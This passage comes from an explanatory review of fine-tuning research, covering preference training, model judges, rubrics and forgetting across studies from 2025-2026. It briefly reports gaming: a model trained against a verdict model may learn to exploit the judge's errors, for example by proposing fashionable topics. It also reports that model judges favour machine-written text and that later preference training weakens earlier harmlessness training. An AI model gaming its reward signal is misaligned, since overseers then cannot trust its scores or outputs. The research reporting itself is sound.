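| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge did as well on papers from after the training period as on earlier ones. It generalised less well between fields. Training on computer science alone raised its accuracy on physics papers by 6.5 points, while training on all fields raised it by 16.8.

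GPT-5.4, with no training on citations, scored 81.6% on the papers up to 2024. The trained judge beat it by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 was better on computer science. As with the management pitches, a strong untuned model was already good at comparing two papers. For the smallest models, part of the gain came from learning to choose the same paper whichever order the two appeared in. A model with 1.5 billion weights started at 5.3%, far below random guessing, so its choices had mostly depended on that order.

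Citations are a doubtful measure of taste. The judge is prompted to pick the paper with more citations, not the better paper, and its reasoning in one published example included "citation momentum". Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are unknown when somebody has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. Tong and colleagues accept that some important papers attract few citations at first.

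They did check for some obvious shortcuts. The judge still improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs of papers linked to the same academic, and on pairs with closely matched topics. The result on reviewers' scores is better evidence, because reviewers usually score a paper before it has collected many citations. Citing authors and reviewers apparently respond to some of the same features, which may include real quality but may also include fashionable subjects.

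### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues then used a 4-billion-weight version of the judge to train "Scientific Thinker", a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up study. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025, Thinker wrote a group of $G$ ideas, and the judge compared every idea with every other. The reward for idea $i$ was its share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of wins for idea } i}{G - 1}.$$

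In a group of four, an idea that beat two of the other three earned a reward of 0.67. The team used these rewards to train Thinker with GRPO.

On 200 other papers, the 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas beat those of the same model before training 81.5% of the time. When the judge used in training was a Qwen model that had not learned from citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising against a judge of some kind, and the judge's training on citations added 8.5 percentage points.

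Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) chose the winning idea by majority vote. No person judged the ideas or carried them out, so the result depends on whether language models can recognise a promising research proposal.

### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that ability in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

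To get more reliable labels, the team had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68% when the scorer reported strong confidence. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimates that another researcher would agree with their labels 77% of the time.

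The best untuned model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. The other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

The models erred partly because they often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question behind it. The researchers had instructions not to focus on this, and the models saw the same instructions. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

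Baig and colleagues also put examples of the researchers' verdicts in the prompt. This helped only some models, and the models' explanations often relied on crude rules about things like which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training on many more verdicts might improve the models' judgement, or it might only teach them more of these rules.

These results make the win rates for Scientific Thinker hard to trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to one of its three judges, was among the models that did no better than guessing. However, one model wrote all the proposals in TASTE, so they may be closer in quality than ideas a model wrote before and after training. Even so, a few dozen comparisons by researchers who didn't know which model had written each idea would be better evidence than hundreds by language models.

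### Predicting a verdict and deserving one

The journal-decision models weaken the claim that SFT cannot teach judgement. Even if topic explains much of their accuracy, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was also better at choosing between two pitches, a task it had not been trained on. SFT can teach a model some of how experts choose when the model only has to give the choice, but these models can only sort ideas that other people have had.

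A verdict also contains very little information about how to do the work. A label with four values carries at most two bits, so all 4,479 management labels carry no more than 8,958 bits, about as much as 1,120 characters of plain text. That may be enough to adjust how a model ranks ideas it already understands, but it can't teach a model how to design a study. The records also leave out most failures, because even the "limited" pitches come from published articles. The models saw no ideas that every journal had rejected or that their authors had abandoned.

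A developer can still use a verdict model to improve another model's work, either by having it pick the best of several drafts or by using its choices as a reward to train the writing model, as Tong and colleagues did. Training can produce better work than picking, which is limited to the best existing draft, but the writing model may also learn to exploit the verdict model's mistakes. For example, it may propose fashionable topics if the verdict model has learned to favour them.

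For essay feedback, a developer could split the task in the same way. One model would learn from teachers' comments whether to correct or to ask, and would output only that choice. Another would write the comment. This would keep the phrasing from outweighing the decision in training. But even if the first model correctly predicted that the driverless-car essay needs a question, the second could still write "Why is this relevant?"

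## Three projects in which preference pairs added little

Three projects from 2026 trained models on thousands of preference pairs and gained little or nothing over supervised fine-tuning. In one, on Islamic ethics, specialists had themselves rejected the losing answers. In the other two, on code completion and on descriptions of lectures, no expert compared the answers.

### Demonstrations and pairs from Islamic scholars

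In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted a model whose answers fit a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. The framework allows more than one answer to some questions. Under it, a model should, for instance, separate points on which scholars agree from those they dispute, and notice the assumptions built into a question.

Seven specialists spent about a year on the data. They put each question to three language models and marked every answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. If any answer was unacceptable, they kept the question and wrote, edited or picked a good answer to it. This produced 2,782 demonstrations. It also produced 5,386 preference pairs with almost no extra work, because each unacceptable answer could serve as the rejected half of a pair.

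The team then trained three versions of a Gemma model with 4 billion weights. All three went through SFT on about 2.9 million general demonstrations and DPO on about 190,000 general pairs. The baseline used only this data. The second version added the specialists' demonstrations to the SFT stage, and the third also added their pairs to the DPO stage. Three senior specialists, who had led the work on the framework, compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written which.

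| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and expert SFT | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline and expert SFT with DPO | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Expert SFT and expert SFT with DPO | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

Only about one demonstration in a thousand came from the specialists, but those few changed the model a great deal, more than the usual argument about supervised fine-tuning would lead us to expect. Some of the gain may be due to length, since the average answer grew from 152 words to 340 and longer answers tended to win.

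The gain also varied with who had written the questions. On questions from the first team of specialists, the assessors preferred the SFT model 80.0% of the time and the baseline 6.7%. The figures were 33.3% and 20.7% for the second team, and 40.7% and 16.0% for the third. The first team had written or edited nearly all of its demonstrations and the third about 90%, whereas the second had taken 47% of its demonstrations unchanged from language models. The second team supplied more than twice as many demonstrations as the third but saw a smaller gain, so quantity does not explain the order of the gains. However, the teams covered different subjects, so this only hints that experts' own writing helped.

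Adding the preference pairs had much less effect. The assessors preferred the DPO version in 126 judgements and the SFT version in 94. When Sencar and colleagues reduced the three judgements on each question to a majority vote, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Many questions ended in a tie or a three-way split, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The assessors also barely agreed on this comparison. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, was 0.036. One assessor preferred the DPO version 37.3% of the time and the SFT version 24.0%, another preferred DPO 36.7% of the time and SFT 28.0%, and the third preferred each about equally often (10.0% and 10.7%).

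The pairs may also have done some harm. Two of the assessors recorded 37 cases in which both the baseline and the DPO version failed. In 16 of those, the same assessor had preferred the SFT version to the baseline on the same question. Since the DPO version came out slightly ahead overall, it must have done better on other questions.

Overlap with the SFT data helps explain why the pairs added so little. Every question had already appeared in that data, and in 91% of pairs the preferred answer was one that the specialists had written, so most of the new information was in the rejected answers. Those rejections were real expert decisions, which few of the earlier projects had. But telling an unacceptable answer from a good one is much easier than choosing between two defensible answers, and the SFT model may already have learned to avoid the worst mistakes. Only 487 pairs compared two models'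 answers. In the rest, the difference between a scholar's prose and a model's could have revealed which answer was preferred, as it did with the teachers' comments.

### Completing code without inventing names

Code editors use a language model to suggest completions as a programmer types. The model receives the code before and after a gap and has to fill it. Small models often fill it with a call to a function that does not exist in the project. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) tried to train two Qwen code models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, to avoid this error.

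They collected about 400,000 gaps from public code in eight programming languages. The developer's original code was the preferred completion. For the rejected one, three OpenAI models wrote a plausible mistake of a specified kind: an invented function name, a made-up argument, an undefined variable or an import that does not exist. Nobody compared the two completions or ran the code to confirm that the rejected one was wrong.

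The team trained on the same 100,000 pairs in three ways. SFT used only the preferred completions. DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) used both completions in each pair. ORPO adds a penalty on rejected completions to the ordinary SFT loss. The main test, Delulu, measures how many of 1,950 completions match the developer's code exactly.

| Exact matches on Delulu | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
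|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 42.9% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 61.7% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 24.2% |
| DPO, with surplus lines removed | 16.9% | 25.8% |

SFT and ORPO practically tied, while DPO left both models far worse than before training. The main text presents the three methods as alternatives and does not say whether DPO started from the SFT model, so the comparison may not test the two-stage pipeline. On a separate test of 409 gaps in Python code, however, the smaller model did better after DPO than after SFT in all three categories.

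Erfanian and colleagues give two reasons why SFT was enough. The first is that they had chosen the training targets carefully. If a strong model rates a mistake as plausible, the gap is difficult, and practice on difficult gaps teaches a small model most of what it would learn from seeing the mistake itself.

Their experiments support this only weakly. To measure difficulty, they asked three other models whether each wrong completion looked correct. The larger Qwen model scored 32.7% when trained on 5,000 easy gaps, 37.4% on 5,000 medium gaps and 37.7% on 5,000 hard gaps. With about 16,600 gaps per level, the differences shrank to less than a percentage point. The main SFT run did not select gaps by difficulty. In another experiment, training on 5,000 randomly drawn gaps scored only 18.7%, so results from sets this small depend heavily on something other than difficulty.

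All of those small runs left the model worse than before training. It scored 26.9% with 20,000 gaps and 61.7% with 50,000, the same as with 100,000. A simpler explanation for SFT's success is that the team had many demonstrations, each with a known right answer. Yin and colleagues' theory also predicts that SFT is enough in that situation.

The second reason is that DPO does not necessarily teach the model where to stop. In this task, a completion has to end exactly at the edge of the gap. Each SFT target ends there, so the model learns to stop as part of learning the answer. DPO only raises the probability of the preferred completion relative to the rejected one, and the model can achieve this while still producing completions that run past the gap.

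The team tested this by cutting every completion to the same number of lines as the developer's. For the larger DPO model, this raised a measure of character overlap with the right answer from 0.36 to 0.62, so the model had written far too much. But exact matches rose by only 1.6 points, compared with a gap of 37.5 points between DPO and SFT, and most of the DPO model's completions were still wrong.

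Likelihood displacement may explain more of the collapse. It tends to be worse when the two completions in a pair are similar, and here they often differ in a single name. Razin and colleagues prevented such damage with an SFT term in the loss, and ORPO, whose loss includes an SFT term, did not collapse. The log-probabilities of the preferred completions during training would show whether this explanation is right.

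### Describing lecture slides for blind students

Audio description tells people who cannot see a screen, in spoken words, what is on it. In a lecture, it has to fit into the speaker's pauses and explain phrases such as "this term here". Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, compiled 45 rules for such descriptions, some from professional guidelines and some of their own, then trained small models to follow them.

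The demonstrations came from three large language models, which had the rules in their prompt. The preference pairs were of two kinds:

- In 2,501 "natural" pairs, language models had written both descriptions of the same moment. Gemini 3.1 Pro watched a 16-second clip and chose the better one. It had also written some of the candidates.
- In 1,039 "controlled" pairs, the descriptions gave the same facts but differed in one respect, such as length or style. The one that followed the rules was preferred automatically.

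The researchers showed Gemini each natural pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Gemini reversed its verdict on 14.7% of the 2,961 pairs, and another 6.4% ended in ties or unreadable replies. The researchers flagged the inconsistent pairs but did not discard them for that reason.

They then ran DPO on nine SFT models with 2 to 8 billion weights, three times each. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and how many of the nine models improved.

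| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with reference descriptions | 0.344 | 0.321 | 0 of 9 |
| Rule-following, by fixed checks | 0.839 | 0.745 | 0 of 9 |
| Rule-following, with two further checks by small models | 0.828 | 0.785 | 2 of 9 |
| Score from GPT-3.5 | 0.635 | 0.687 | 7 of 9 |
| Score from GPT-5.5 (out of 10) | 5.37 | 6.32 | Only this model tested |

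Measuring overlap with the references favours SFT, because the same models wrote the references and the SFT demonstrations. The fall in rule-following is harder to discount, since a third of the pairs were meant to teach the rules. An automatic score for how well the text matched the image rose for all nine models, but just reading out the slide's title also scores highly on that measure.

In direct comparisons on 150 moments, two model judges found no clear winner. The 95% interval for SFT's win rate was 39% to 71% with one judge and 47% to 78% with the other. The image-match score and a language model's rating were the only measures on which most of the nine models improved. A language model had also chosen the better description in most of the pairs, so DPO may have taught the small models to write what large ones rate highly.

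Four blind or partially sighted people also took part, each judging 400 of the pairs by ear. They did not compare the SFT and DPO models. On natural pairs they agreed with one another only 52.8% of the time, close to chance, so there may have been little shared preference for DPO to learn. On controlled pairs they agreed 70.4% of the time.

When two descriptions differed in length, the raters usually preferred the longer one, contrary to the rules. GPT-5.5, applying the rules, matched their choices in only 16.5% of 97 judgements on such pairs. Yet the training pairs had marked the rule-following description as better. The raters heard each description on its own, so a long one never covered the lecturer's voice, and they might have chosen differently in a real lecture. But Psychias and Gao had trained the models on a standard and a machine's verdicts, not on the preferences of the people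 who would listen.

### Model judges that prefer machine writing

Gemini's reversals alone probably did not ruin the lecture pairs. If order decided the verdict in 14.7% of cases and the labels on those pairs were random, about 7% of the natural pairs would be mislabelled. Random errors partly cancel out in training. A judge that always errs in the same direction does more damage, and comparing both orders cannot detect this because it gives the same wrong verdict in both.

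Researchers at Meta found a consistent preference of this sort in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer-science papers and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. A model judge then compared the replacement with the original in both orders. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were both writers and judges.

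The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and judge. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 write a rubric, a list of grading criteria, for each task, and the AI-written section scored higher every time with these rubrics. According to Meta, under the rubrics, sections gained marks for broad coverage and fluent prose, and experts lost marks for things they had left out on purpose. Deciding what to leave out is a good example of expert judgement.

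A rubric that never favours the expert is not measuring what the expert does well. These percentages do not prove that the judges were wrong in every case, however, since a published introduction can be worse than its replacement.

Average accuracy can hide such a bias. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built LitBench, a test of 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, and found that the best untrained model judge agreed with people's preferences 73% of the time. Suppose a judge with that accuracy labels 100 pairs, and the more polished answer is worse in 30 of them. The judge could be right on all of the other 70 but on only three of those 30, so it would choose the more polished answer in 90% of the pairs where that answer is worse.

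DPO cannot correct this, because its loss contains nothing about who chose or why. Training fits the model to whatever the judge rewards, and can exaggerate it, as in the example of the teachers who split 60 to 40. Take a model that is equally likely to write an introduction in an expert's manner or a chatbot's, and a judge that picks the chatbot's 63.5% of the time, the lowest rate Meta found. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best DPO model would write in the chatbot's manner about 250 times as often as in the expert's, because

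$$\left(\frac{0.635}{0.365}\right)^{1/0.1} \approx 254.$$

Real training usually stops well short of this solution, but it moves in that direction. More pairs from the same judge would only make the judge's preference easier to learn. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning if the judge supplies the reward.

### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

Meta's remedy was to change the grader before training the writer. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, Meta's fuller report from October, present it as a way to make AI research agents communicate better. As Novaknown describes the method, it has four steps:

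1. Collect passages by experts and have a model write an alternative to each.
2. Grade both with rubrics, and revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages score higher.
3. Train the writing model by reinforcement learning, with the new rubrics supplying the reward.
4. Look for weaknesses in the improved writer's text, revise the instructions again and repeat.

In a first check with 52 sections from 13 papers, the expert sections initially scored 4.2 points below the AI-written ones on papers kept out of the revision process. After seven rounds of revisions to the criteria, they scored 2.76 points above them. Better criteria could therefore reverse the judges' preference for the AI-written sections.

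The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,243 paper sections. It scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three new rubrics, on a scale where the human originals score 10. In blind comparisons on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred it to the untrained model 16 times out of 18. For stories, the rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, and readers preferred the trained model 19 times out of 20. For Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. Meta attributes the small gain partly to the weaker judge that supplied the rewards.

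Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had solved "AI slop", the popular name for fluent but empty machine writing. The human evidence is 38 comparisons between the trained model and the untrained one. These show that training improved the writing, but to find out how much of the improvement came from the expert-aligned rubrics, readers would have to compare the trained model with one trained on ordinary rubrics.

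The method also assumes that the expert's passage is always the better one. Revising a rubric until the experts' passages score higher could produce criteria that identify either good decisions or academic writing style. Preference pairs labelled by source have the same weakness, but here it affects the grader instead of the writing model. Asking experts to choose between two passages by the same model, and checking whether the rubric scores their choice higher, would help show which of the two the criteria identify.

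Experts can also check a judge by reading the texts it selects. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models to score the quality of writing, then used them to pick the best of several revisions. Nine experienced writers agreed with the selection 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. A developer who needs more pairs than specialists can label could use such a model to label the pairs whose scores differ widely and send the close ones to the specialists.

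## General capabilities after each stage

A hospital or school that trains a model for one job usually also wants it to keep following instructions and doing sums. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) trained a small model, the 3-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2, for statistics and checked at every stage whether it had lost such abilities. They used three tests: GSM8K, which has 1,319 school maths word problems; ARC, which has school science questions; and a set of 287 multiple-choice questions from a practice website for AP Statistics, an introductory American course.

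### A statistics model from start to finish

Zeng and Huang tried three pipelines. Two started from the base version of Llama, which only continues text, and began with more next-token training on statistical papers and definitions (continued pretraining). Both then used SFT and DPO, but one added general instruction training before them. Neither pipeline detectably improved the model's knowledge of statistics, as AP scores stayed between 25.8% and 26.5%, where guessing would score 20%. DPO also made the model worse at arithmetic, lowering its GSM8K score from 33.9% to 27.9% in one pipeline and from 36.5% to 27.0% in the other. Zeng and Huang think the model followed instructions too poorly to learn from the pairs.

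The third pipeline started from the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and it worked better.

| | GSM8K | ARC | AP Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 64.4% | 43.6% | 37.6% |
| After SFT | 54.6% | 40.6% | 41.1% |
| After DPO | 59.0% | 41.8% | 41.5% |
| After final fine-tuning | 58.8% | 40.6% | 41.5% |

After SFT, the model solved 130 fewer word problems than before and answered ten more statistics questions correctly. After DPO, it solved 58 more word problems than after SFT and answered one more statistics question correctly. The loss in arithmetic after SFT is far too large to be chance, but the gain in statistics could be, since a score on 287 questions has a 95% margin of error of nearly ±6 percentage points.

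The team trained one of its eight SFT versions only on GSM8K's practice problems. That version still answered six more AP questions correctly, twice the gain of a version trained on statistics without the word problems. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from something simpler than learning statistics, such as answering with a single letter when the prompt asks for one. The same version's GSM8K score fell from 64.4% to 55.1%, although its training problems came from the same collection as the test. People wrote the GSM8K solutions, and most are short, so imitating them may have replaced a more reliable method the model already had.

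The training data can also explain why arithmetic recovered after DPO. About half of the 4,775 preference pairs were about mathematics, so the DPO stage was partly more practice for GSM8K. ARC was less related to the training data, but its scores changed little. Zeng and Huang write that they used ARC's easy questions, yet every ARC score they published corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,172, the size of the harder set. With that many questions, a loss of three points is of borderline statistical significance, and the later changes of about one point mean little.

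The SFT version in the table, v3.4, gave DPO its best result. Its data repeated the statistical material two or three times, included the GSM8K problems once, and left out the general conversations that most other versions used. The team also ran DPO on two other versions:

| SFT version | GSM8K: SFT – DPO | ARC: SFT – DPO | AP Statistics: SFT – DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 58.5% – 57.9% | 40.4% – 40.3% | 39.7% – 40.1% |
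| v3.3 | 53.6% – 57.2% | 36.8% – 41.1% | 41.5% – 41.5% |
| v3.4 | 54.6% – 59.0% | 40.6% – 41.8% | 41.1% – 41.5% |

DPO raised the two lower GSM8K scores and slightly reduced the highest. This left the three models within two points of one another, but none returned to 64.4%.

Zeng and Huang tried GRPO before DPO. On v2, with each of three GRPO settings, the model answered one or two more statistics questions correctly, but its GSM8K score fell by between 1.4 and 4.6 points. One setting also cut the ARC score from 40.4% to 35.3%. They dropped GRPO because its results depended heavily on the settings and because it often improved statistics slightly at the expense of general ability. Their conclusion that DPO was consistently better rests mainly on versions they never trained with GRPO. On v2, the only version trained with both, DPO added one correct statistics answer and lowered the GSM8K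 score by 0.7 points, a smaller loss than with GRPO but not a recovery.

The last stage used questions from a statistics forum and from a database of statistical concepts. A full pass through them lowered all three scores, so the team limited this stage to 150 small updates and called the result StatLLaMA. It scores no higher than the DPO model on any of the three tests. Researchers with statistical training judged its answers to sample questions better than the original Llama's, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the last stage.

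### A fifth of the learning rate

SFT caused the forgetting in this pipeline, so an obvious remedy is to make it gentler. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a smaller learning rate helps. They trained three models at learning rates of 0.000005 and 0.000001 on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 exercises in which a model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical value. The exercises include worked reasoning for the model to imitate. The general score is the average of IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K and HumanEval (writing short programs).

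| | MedCalc, larger rate | MedCalc, smaller rate | General, larger rate | General, smaller rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.8% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 78.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.1% | 55.9% | 26.6% | 67.3% |
| Average | 55.8% | 53.4% | 38.1% | 69.2% |

On average, models trained at the smaller learning rate scored 2.4 points lower on medical accuracy and 31 points higher on general ability than those trained at the larger rate. Gemma scored higher on both at the smaller rate. Many of the studies that had found severe forgetting used the larger rate or one four times as high, so SFT's reputation for causing forgetting may be partly due to high learning rates.

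Training at the smaller rate probably still caused some forgetting. When the researchers averaged the trained Gemma's weights with the original ones, its general score rose to 76.4%, which suggests that training had lowered it by about nine points. But the averaged model scored only 25.7% on MedCalc, so it was little use for medicine.

A small learning rate can reduce performance on the new task more when the model has more to learn. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), the new task was Galician, a language of north-western Spain. After ordinary SFT, Qwen3-4B won 89.0% of comparisons with its untrained self, counting ties as half, but its scores on four general benchmarks fell by 14.3 points on average. A small learning rate reduced that drop to 0.7 points, but also reduced the win rate to 77.5%. The trade-off was much better for a second model, whose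 average drop shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8 while its win rate fell only from 97% to 94%.

Lin and colleagues also derived an upper limit on forgetting that fits these results. Suppose that training has to lower the loss on specialist text by $\Delta$, and that each update moves the model's probabilities a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the specialist data. The loss on general text then rises by at most

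$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. A smaller learning rate makes $\lambda$ smaller.

The second term comes from the errors of large updates. An update's intended effect grows in proportion to $\lambda$, but its error grows with $\lambda^2$. Covering a total distance $D$ takes $D/\lambda$ updates, so the errors add up to $(D/\lambda) \times \lambda^2 = D\lambda$. If each update is a fifth of the size, covering the same distance takes five times as many updates, but the total error is a fifth as large.

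The first term does not contain $\lambda$, so even tiny steps do not guarantee zero forgetting. The formula gives only an upper bound on forgetting. It also compares runs that improve equally on the specialist text, but in the MedCalc experiment two of the three models learned less medicine at the smaller learning rate, which may partly explain why they forgot less.

The largest safe $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of tokens in an answer to which the model assigns low probability. If worked reasoning has 25 such tokens and a bare label has one, training on the label can safely use steps five times as large. The same pattern appeared on a shopping dataset, where the task was to classify how well a product matched a search. When the answers were labels without reasoning, the larger learning rate did about as well as the smaller one. Training on bare verdicts,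 such as journal tiers, may therefore do less damage to general capabilities than training on experts' prose.

### Less weight on surprising words

The same theory led Lin and colleagues to a method called token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss by

$$w = p^{1/\tau}.$$

Here $p$ is the token's current probability, and $\tau$ is the median, across the answers in the current batch, of each answer's average loss per token. An improbable token gets a small weight, never less than 0.01, and the weight grows as the model learns the token.

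At the larger learning rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.7 points. But plain SFT at the smaller rate had a general score of 69.2%, with nearly the same medical accuracy, so it makes sense to try that first. Adding TALR at the smaller rate raised the general score by 2.4 points and lowered the MedCalc score by 3.3 points.

TALR can also make judgement harder to teach, because it can give almost no weight to the token that carries the decision, at least at first. In the invented doctor's letter, model A gave 39 phrasing tokens a probability of 0.90 each and the drug's name 0.50, for an average loss of 0.12 per token. In a batch of similar letters, $\tau$ would be 0.12, so each phrasing token would get a weight of 0.42 and the drug's name would get the minimum of 0.01. On MedCalc the effect was temporary, and very improbable tokens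 had nearly disappeared by the second pass through the data.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a rule that may suit expert decisions better. It reduces the weight of tokens at positions where the model puts most of its probability on one word, because the worst conflicts arise when the demonstration contains a different word. Positions where the probability is spread over several words keep more of their weight, so a model that gives two drugs similar probabilities would still learn from the doctor's choice.

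LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, limits forgetting in a different way. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model trained on 20 billion tokens of Python code with all its weights updated scored 26.3% on HumanEval and averaged 54.5% on tests of earlier abilities. The largest LoRA version scored 22.4% and 61.7%, and the smallest 16.2% and 63.5%. However, LoRA does not reliably prevent forgetting. In the Galician experiment, Qwen3-4B lost 13.4 points of general ability with LoRA, almost as much as with ordinary SFT, and Zeng and Huang's model lost ten points in arithmetic after an SFT stage that used LoRA.

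### General scores after preference training

DPO's effect on general ability is harder to isolate because DPO usually follows a stage that has already changed the model. Yamamoto and Kawahara measured general ability before and after their style-debiased DPO, which reverses pairs that differ only in style. The average general score changed by +0.002, −0.021 and −0.013 on three models, so the largest loss was about two points in a hundred.

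This is encouraging, but the first stage was continued pretraining rather than SFT, so it doesn't test the two-stage pipeline. The researchers also mixed general-purpose preference pairs into the DPO stage to prevent forgetting, and they had to exclude the end-of-answer token from the loss because otherwise the model repeated itself endlessly. A hospital that ran ordinary DPO on only its physicians' pairs might well see a larger drop in general capabilities.

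Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that a preference stage can change how a model uses its knowledge while mostly preserving the knowledge itself. Their argument rests on a limit on how far the ideal model $\pi^*$ can move from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\Delta r}{\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gain in average reward. The proof is short. The ideal model maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so it must do at least as well on that measure as the reference model, whose divergence from itself is zero.

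The limit is loose in practice. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gain of 1, it allows a divergence of 10, at which the model's typical answer is about 22,000 times as likely as it was before. The limit also covers only prompts like those in the preference data, not arithmetic questions. It describes the ideal solution, so it does not prevent a model from collapsing when trained too long, as the infertility model did.

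### Earlier preferences after later ones

The provider of an instruction-tuned model has usually already trained it to be helpful and safe, so a developer who runs DPO on it is adding a second set of preferences. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, studied what happens to the first set. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO for one goal and then another, using four datasets and trying the goals in both orders.

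The evaluation measured the share of unseen pairs for which the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers was wider than in the original model. A share of 50% means no overall change.

| First goal, then second goal | First goal's share after its own training | Same share after the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% | 55.4% |
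| Detailed, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherent, then detailed | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Following instructions, then honest | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| Honest, then following instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% |

In four of the eight sequences, the second round erased about a third or more of the gain above 50%, and in one other it erased about a sixth. It did little harm to preferences with a very strong signal, such as harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF. Honesty and instruction-following reinforced each other. Training for instructions alone had already raised honesty to 84.3%, so the two sets of labels probably reward much the same answers.

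An average can hide these losses. When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin for helpfulness rose from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of pairs that had improved fell by ten percentage points. The margin must have grown a great deal for a few pairs and shrunk for many others.

The researchers expected that the second goal might push the weights in the opposite direction to the first, but the two directions were almost at right angles in every run. This is weak evidence about the cause, because LoRA trained about 84 million parameters here, and in a space that large almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The study also scored fixed answers instead of having the models write their own, and a model can rank answers well while its own writing gets worse.

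A hospital that trains a model on its physicians' preferences risks weakening the safety training it relied on when it chose the model. The results suggest checking this separately for each preference that matters, since findings for one pair of goals are weak evidence about another.

### From Reddit to the news, and from engines to turkey

Preference training can also make a model apply habits learned in one field to another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) trained models on preferences from one domain and tested them in a second. In the clearest experiment, the models learned from people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and were then also tested on summarising news articles. The table shows how often a model judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to a reference summary.

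| | Reddit posts | News articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods that train on a fixed set of answers specialise too much in the source domain. These methods were DPO, ORPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The difference was 25.7 points for ORPO and 38.0 points for KTO without SFT. GRPO and PPO, which train on the model's own answers, had much smaller or negative differences.

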